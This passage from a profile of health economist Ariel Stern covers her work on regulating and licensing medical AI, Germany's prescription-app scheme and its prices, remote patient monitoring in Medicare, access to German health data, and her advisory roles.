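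This would tell regulators much more than the existing reports do, though a manufacturer can only report changes it knows about, and hospitals may not tell it when their mix of patients changes. Paragon Health Institute (2025) would limit special surveillance of AI to devices that have unpredictable outputs and could cause meaningful harm. Focusing on harm makes sense because regulators have limited time. Predictability is a less useful criterion, because a program that always gives the same answer for the same scan can still fail when a hospital uses it on a different kind of patient.

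### Planning changes in advance

The FDA now has a partial solution to the problem Stern described in 2019. In a predetermined change control plan, a company specifies future changes to its device and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that the plan does not give a device general permission to keep learning by itself or to take on new uses.

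In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2023 and 2025 had a predetermined change control plan. Stern was a co-author, as were Alexander Everhart and Yi Zhu, who had also worked with her on device recalls.

The public documents for these plans were often incomplete. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 90% of the documents listed the intended changes and 83% described how the company would develop and test them. Only 74% explained how it would notify users, and 72% assessed the likely impact. Of those with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, which existing users may not reread, and 30% on contacting users directly.

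Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Timing probably explains some of it, because the FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024 and Alshahrani's yearly counts imply that more than half of the devices in the study received authorization before 2025. Some manufacturers may also have planned no changes worth the extra paperwork. A count for 2026 and 2027 would show whether companies were waiting for the guidance or do not find the plans useful.

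### Licensing AI like a doctor

Change plans work best for a program with one clearly defined task, but a large language model can interpret laboratory results, suggest a dose of antibiotics and answer patients' messages, and several companies may have contributed to the product. In February 2019 Stern co-wrote the Quartz article "We should treat algorithms like prescription drugs." Six years later she and three colleagues preferred to compare medical AI with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

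In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed requiring AI systems to have a license. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, summarized the details in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* A system would first have to pass tests of specific skills and then work under supervision in selected hospitals, much as a young doctor does in residency. Its license would state what it may do, for which patients and how independently. Each hospital could allow fewer uses than the license does, and could switch the system off if its results were poor.

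The system would be retested every year with updated tests, and its developer would report how patients fared. A licensing board could demand a correction or suspend or revoke the license. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm in high-risk tasks, while the developer would be liable in lower-risk tasks that the system performs more independently. According to Medical Dialogues, the authors expect this division of liability to make AI insurance workable, which would remove one obstacle to Stern's 2022 proposal. Insurers would still need good data on failures, but the annual tests and reports could supply some of it.

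In the ICT&Health interview, Stern said that comparing AI with doctors is imperfect but medical licensing is "a framework that works." She could imagine AI systems licensed for narrow tasks they do extremely well, where a human might not have to check every decision. She called "human in the loop" a "politically comforting phrase" that hides large differences between medical settings, and wanted to know which tasks have better results when humans are involved.

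The American College of Physicians wants to limit AI to a supportive role in clinical decisions. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA article that the investment firm Khosla Ventures hosts on its website, rejects the common view that doctors aided by AI will give the best care. Stern's position is between the two and is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare results with and without a doctor for each task.

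Such comparisons would also have to run long enough to detect what she calls clinical deskilling. Radiologists may stop looking for findings that the software has not flagged, and doctors may accept AI-written notes without asking whether they would have judged the case the same way. Doctors whose skills have declined are less likely to catch the software's errors, so their supervision may work in the first year but provide little protection by the tenth.

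The comparison with doctors is weak on exams. A person who passes a hard medical exam can almost certainly do many simpler things that the exam does not cover. An AI that passes may not be able to, because, as Stern noted, AI may be excellent at some tasks and much less reliable at others. She doubts that the US medical licensing exam is the right test for AI. She also complains that everyone is creating their own benchmarks, so nobody can compare the results, and she wants standardized ones. Until they exist, the supervised period in hospitals would have to provide most of the evidence.

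A faulty model can also harm more patients than an incompetent doctor, because it can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. Correcting the model helps all those hospitals at once, but suspending its license could deprive them all of a tool they depend on. A company can also replace a model overnight, so the version examined in an annual test may no longer be in use. The licensing board would have to decide which changes require a new test, a problem the FDA has always had with software.

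In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same journal issue, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcomed the proposal's flexibility but called it a "clever thought experiment." They thought that existing rules could handle many single-purpose tools, and that some central regulator would still have to examine a model's potential for harm before doctors use it. They also questioned whether anyone could build licensing bodies with enough expertise in AI. The proposal partly addresses these concerns. It would ideally put a new federal board in charge, but it also suggests that the FDA could do the initial assessment and state medical boards could handle later discipline.

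Using medical boards raises a different objection, that doctors would help police their potential competitors. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would also have states license autonomous AI, but it declares that regulation must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. Its board would include technologists as well as clinicians, which seems sensible provided the technologists do not work for the companies seeking licenses.

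The idea has gained support since 2025. According to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter endorsed it in JAMA, especially for systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks without supervision. But a federal licensing board would presumably need an act of Congress, and doctors are already using AI. Stern said some print out patients' records, black out the names with a marker, photograph the pages and upload them to free chatbots. She was particularly worried about Europe, where OpenEvidence, an AI tool many American doctors use to consult medical research, has been unavailable since April 2026.

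## Move to Germany and present role in Potsdam

Stern moved to Germany in stages. In 2020 and 2021 she spent a sabbatical from Harvard as director for international health economics at the Health Innovation Hub in Berlin, which Harvard Medical School's *Ariel Stern* describes as an independent think tank of the German health ministry. She already knew Berlin from earlier stays, but in the June 2026 interview with ICT&Health she called the year "a crash course in German health policy." Germany had just begun to pay for health apps. With Jan Brönneke and others she described the new scheme in *Harvard Business Review* in December 2020, and in 2021 they published a handbook for companies wanting to use it.

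Stern was a visiting scholar in 2021–2022 at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, just outside Berlin, where she had taught in the master's program in digital health since 2020. On June 6, 2023, the institute announced that she had won an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, which brings 3.5 million euros over five years. It is Germany's most valuable international research award, according to the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Health economist Ariel Dora Stern joins HPI with Humboldt Professorship* (2023). The federal research ministry funds the award, and the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation selects the recipients from leading researchers who work abroad. Stern was one of eight recipients for 2024, and she started that April.

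The institute was founded in 1998 and specializes in computing, which makes it an unusual base for an economist. Since 2016 it has run a Digital Engineering Faculty jointly with the University of Potsdam (University of Potsdam, 2023), so Stern is a professor at both. Her professional reasons for moving were the institute's interdisciplinary approach, its good students and the chance to build something, including her own team. She helped choose the name of her chair, "Digital Health, Economics and Policy," and said in ICT&health's *'We need to create a positive culture around innovation'* (2025) that it was the first title of her career to reflect how interdisciplinary her work is.

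Her group applies data science to health data. She teaches health economics, regulation and product development. Since 2024 she has also chaired the institute's Digital Health Innovation Forum, a conference for researchers and people from business and politics. In heise online's *Health economist wants to bring more science to the digital health community*, she said that she was often the only professor at digital health conferences, though many people there wanted to hear about current research.

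The professorship came with plans for Stern to lead a new research center, the Center for Interdisciplinary Science for Digital Technology in Health. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's *Ariel D. Stern* describes it as a think tank "set to be created" that would train junior researchers and lead public debate. Stern's CV of June 2026 lists even minor advisory roles but not the center, so it had probably not opened by then.

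She has kept several ties to the United States. In February 2025 she became an adjunct full professor in the department of artificial intelligence and human health at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, which has a partnership with the Hasso Plattner Institute. Since 2026 she has co-directed a Harvard Medical School course for professionals on technology in care delivery. Her grants include three from a program that her institute runs with MIT. Two are for projects on how people and AI systems work together in health care, and the third is for a project on using evidence from everyday care to build trust in digital treatments. In 2026 she also became a fellow of the Hertie School in Berlin.

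### Apps on prescription

A 2019 law allows German doctors and psychotherapists to prescribe certain health apps, which statutory health insurers then pay for. These apps are called DiGAs, short for the German for "digital health applications." They can run on a phone or in a browser, and help patients treat or manage conditions such as depression, tinnitus or obesity. Patients with the right diagnosis can also apply directly to their insurer for one.

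The GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory health insurers, describes the procedure in its annual report on DiGA. A company applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM), which has three months to check data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence. If the company can already prove that the app benefits patients' health or improves their care in a way that matters to them, the app gets a permanent listing. Without that proof, a lower-risk app may get a provisional listing, and insurers pay for it while the company collects the evidence. The company has 12 months to do this, or 24 at most. BfArM then either makes the listing permanent or removes the app. Higher-risk apps need proof from the start.

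The company sets the price for the first year. A negotiated price applies from the 13th month, but the insurers cannot negotiate until the trial period is over. If that takes longer than a year, they keep paying the company's price and later claim back the difference.

Stern praised the scheme in 2024 because companies know in advance what evidence they need and that insurers will pay if they provide it. Her research on pioneer devices had suggested that American companies lacked advance guidance on evidence. She added that digital products collect data as patients use them, which could reveal, for example, that an app works less well for women than expected.

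Still, she thinks the German scheme and a similar one in France do not go far enough, because both rely mainly on a single decision while software keeps changing. In 2023 she, Brönneke and two other economists published a paper on "dynamic" health technology assessment. Under this approach, a company launches its product with strong evidence that it is safe and effective, assessors re-evaluate it at regular intervals, and the payment changes with the results. A company could then earn more by improving its app, whereas a one-time assessment gives it less reason to do so.

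How often to re-evaluate would depend on the product. Stern accepts that regulators could not examine every update individually and that start-ups could not afford it. Evidence is the harder problem, because a good clinical trial can take longer than the time between two versions of an app. In a foreword to *DiGA-Report 2025*, a report for the app makers' association (Meskendahl and Bachmann, 2026), Stern and the neurologist Lars Masanneck argued that standard study methods often cannot answer the most important questions about digital products. They want researchers to develop better methods without lowering standards, and until that happens it will be unclear exactly what a dynamic assessment would measure.

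### Proof and prices

By the end of 2025 BfArM had listed 74 apps. Only 14 had proof of benefit from the start. Of the 60 with provisional listings, 34 later became permanent, 10 were still in their trial period, and BfArM had removed 16, leaving 58 on the list.

The app makers emphasize that 34 of the 50 apps that completed the trial period succeeded. The insurers emphasize that four in five apps entered the scheme without proof, and that one in five of the 34 got a permanent listing only for a narrower use than the original. Some failures are to be expected in a scheme that tries out unproven products. How much insurers pay during the trial period matters more, and their complaint about that is strong.

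Patients had activated about 1.6 million prescriptions by the end of 2025, at a cost of about 400 million euros, more than 170 million of it in 2025. Companies set an average price of 544 euros, usually for three months' use. For the 40 apps that have a negotiated price, the average fell from 552 to 227 euros, or by 59%. This is more than twice the 24.5% reduction that Stern and her colleagues found for cancer drugs, which also entered the German market at a price the company chose. Insurers' stronger bargaining position against small companies may explain part of the difference, but the difference also suggests that many app makers start with a very high price.

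sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, shows how the rules can fail. BfArM listed it provisionally in October 2022 and removed it two years later for lack of proof. The company sued, and a court ordered BfArM to put the app back on the list while the case continued. Insurers therefore paid 690 euros per prescription for more than three years. The company entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, so the insurers will probably not recover the more than 10 million euros they may be owed. BfArM removed the app again in January 2026.

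The quality of the evidence is also in dispute. BfArM's president, Karl Broich, wrote in another foreword to the makers' report that companies with permanent listings have consistently submitted randomized trials. But he also cited a 2025 review of 23 studies. According to the review, the studies varied considerably in design, length and what they measured, and readers should check the reported effects for bias. One likely source of bias is that patients usually know whether they have been given the app, which can affect how they rate their symptoms. Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg announced a more critical study of the apps in a 2025 press release, *Hohe Preise trotz mangelhaft nachgewiesener Wirksamkeit* ("High prices despite poorly proven effectiveness").

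Germany has since adopted something close to Stern's idea. Under rules in force since February 1, 2026, companies must regularly report how long and how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. BfArM will publish the results, and part of the negotiated price must depend on performance. Insurers and app makers both say this creates a lot of bureaucracy and no useful knowledge. Performance-based pay was also due to start in January 2026, but the first data are not due until April 2027.

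Their criticism of the data is partly right. In a registry of rheumatology patients that Broich cites, 51% of app users reported that their symptoms improved, but without a comparison group nobody knows how many would have improved anyway. Figures on use are more informative, since an app that patients abandon after a week is unlikely to be worth 227 euros. Assessors would need comparisons between patients to judge whether an update improved an app, and the new rules do not provide them.

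The insurers want to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. The AOK group of insurers repeated both demands in August 2026 and, according to APOTHEKE ADHOC's *AOK fordert Verbot von Rezeptservices* ("AOK demands ban on prescription services"), also called for a compulsory test period and a contribution from patients. A medical technology association had already objected, in E-HEALTH-COM's *DiGA-Bericht* (2026), that the insurers' report focuses too much on costs. By October the argument had turned to further price cuts, judging by the headline of Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* ("Digital association warns of new DiGA discounts") (2026).

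The case for changing the prices is stronger than the case for ending the trials. By the GKV-Spitzenverband's own figures, first-year prices above the negotiated level have cost insurers 56 million euros that they cannot reclaim. Insurers paid just under 8 million euros in the first year for apps that BfArM later removed. They may also lose more than 25 million euros in later payments for such apps, but a lower starting price would have reduced those losses too. A modest fixed price during the trial period would protect insurers and still let small companies earn money while they gather evidence.

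### Remote monitoring in Medicare

When Stern moved to Potsdam, she planned to do more research on how new technology changes care, with remote patient monitoring as a main topic. Patients take readings such as blood pressure at home, and a device sends the readings to their care team. Medicare began paying for a broad program of this kind in 2019 (Curtis and Willig, 2023, *Uptake of Remote Physiologic Monitoring in the US Medicare Program*). Stern has studied the results with Mitchell Tang, now at Columbia University, and Ateev Mehrotra, now at Brown University. Mehrotra also worked with her on the proposal to license medical AI.

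Their 2022 study found that billing for remote monitoring more than quadrupled in the first year of the pandemic. But according to Healio's *Increase in remote patient monitoring driven by small number of PCPs* (2022), 342 of 336,113 primary care providers, about one in a thousand, accounted for 69% of claims in 2020. National totals were therefore weak evidence of what happens when an ordinary practice adopts the technology.

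The three researchers and Felippe Marcondes of Massachusetts General Hospital addressed that question in 2025. They identified 754 primary care practices that began billing Medicare for remote monitoring between 2019 and 2021, and followed them through 2023. TechTarget's *Adopting RPM linked to 20% hike in Medicare revenue* reports that they matched 98.1% of these practices, or about 740, to 2,215 similar practices that had not adopted remote monitoring.

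Medicare revenue rose by 20% in the practices that adopted monitoring, relative to the others. Most of the increase came from billing for the monitoring itself. About a quarter of the increase, equal to about 5% of revenue, came from more office visits and care management, according to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Remote Patient Monitoring Boosts Primary Care Revenue and Care Capacity*. The researchers found no sign that monitoring some patients left less time for the rest. The practices saw more patients overall, and much of the additional care went to people with more serious illness.

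Matching makes the two groups alike in the features the researchers could observe, but it can't rule out that a practice took up monitoring because it was already expanding. Hiring two nurses, for example, could lead a practice both to start monitoring patients and to see more of them. Tang and his colleagues seem aware of this, since AJMC (2025) quotes their call for research on how new technology and support staff work together. The study also covers only traditional Medicare and misses monitoring that practices did not bill for.

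Practices also have to pay for devices and for staff to read the results, so the revenue is not all profit. The same 20% is a cost to Medicare, and could reach billions of dollars if most practices took up monitoring. Whether that is good value depends on how much patients' health improves, which the 2025 study was not designed to measure. The study suggests using evidence to limit how long Medicare pays for monitoring and for which patients. This seems sensible, since a patient whose blood pressure has been stable for a year probably gains little from another year of daily readings.

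### German health data

Stern could do this research because Medicare gives researchers access, under safeguards, to claims data on its entire population. In 2024 she said that a comparable study of how a new technology spreads across Germany was not possible. Machine-learning researchers at her institute were using American, British and Finnish data. She considered this a problem for patients as well as researchers, because German patients and hospitals differ from foreign ones, so an algorithm trained elsewhere may not work as well in Germany.

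Stern estimates that German hospitals are 10 to 12 years behind American ones in digitization. The United States passed a law in 2009 that provided more than 40 billion dollars for digital systems in hospitals, and Germany's equivalent followed in 2020 with 4.3 billion euros. The United States has almost four times as many people, so the gap is smaller per person, at about 130 dollars against 52 euros. She sees one advantage in Germany's late start, the chance to learn from American mistakes. In the 2026 interview she warned that adding digital technology to a broken health system only produces "a broken digital system."

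Access to data has improved since 2024. A national Health Data Lab opened on October 9, 2025, with data on about 74.5 million people in statutory health insurance. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Germany’s Digitalisation Strategy for Health and Care* (2026) sets a target of at least 300 research projects, under way or completed, by the end of 2026. These data could be better than Medicare's in the range of ages they cover, since Medicare's are mostly on people over 65. But the ministry is still working on ways to link the data to other records, such as dates of death, and expects links to cancer registries only by 2028.

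Stern said in June 2026 that getting data in Germany was "still very much a struggle," and that the country was building what she had used in the United States a decade earlier. The next month the German cabinet approved a bill meant to make health data easier to use for research, as APOTHEKE ADHOC's *Digitalisierung* reported. The bill had a hearing on October 14, according to *Digitalgesetz schafft wichtige Grundlagen für eine bessere Gesundheitsversorgung* (2026) ("Digital law lays important foundations for better health care"), in which the pharmaceutical association Pharma Deutschland welcomed the plan but warned of new barriers to access.

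Another way to get German data is through the Innovation Fund of the Federal Joint Committee, the body that decides what statutory insurance covers. Stern complained in 2024 that applicants need a health insurer as a partner, which she considered a poor substitute for direct access to national data. She has since won money from the fund for DEKODE, a project that studies whether patients use digital health products as intended. It runs from 2026 to 2028 with a budget of 1.95 million euros. In the DiGA scheme, for example, patients never activate about 18% of the apps that doctors prescribe or insurers approve.

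### Advisory and investor roles

Stern has been a venture partner and angel investor with Springboard Health Angels since 2022. She advises Proximie, which connects surgeons remotely and was the subject of one of her Harvard cases. In June 2026 she joined the strategic advisory board of Evidentli, a health data company. Until 2024 she advised HumanFirst, which the research company ICON then bought. According to Harvard Medical School's page, she also advises many health care start-ups.

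Stern also advises several nonprofit and research bodies, including the Peterson Health Technology Institute in the United States, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich and Germany's society for digital medicine. Since 2023 she has belonged to an OECD expert group on AI in health.

These roles are relevant because many digital health companies would benefit from the clearer rules and more flexible payment she recommends. The roles also give her direct knowledge of the problems such companies face. Some of her proposals would not suit them, since regular re-evaluation could lower the price of a weak product, and limits on monitoring would reduce what suppliers of monitoring can sell.
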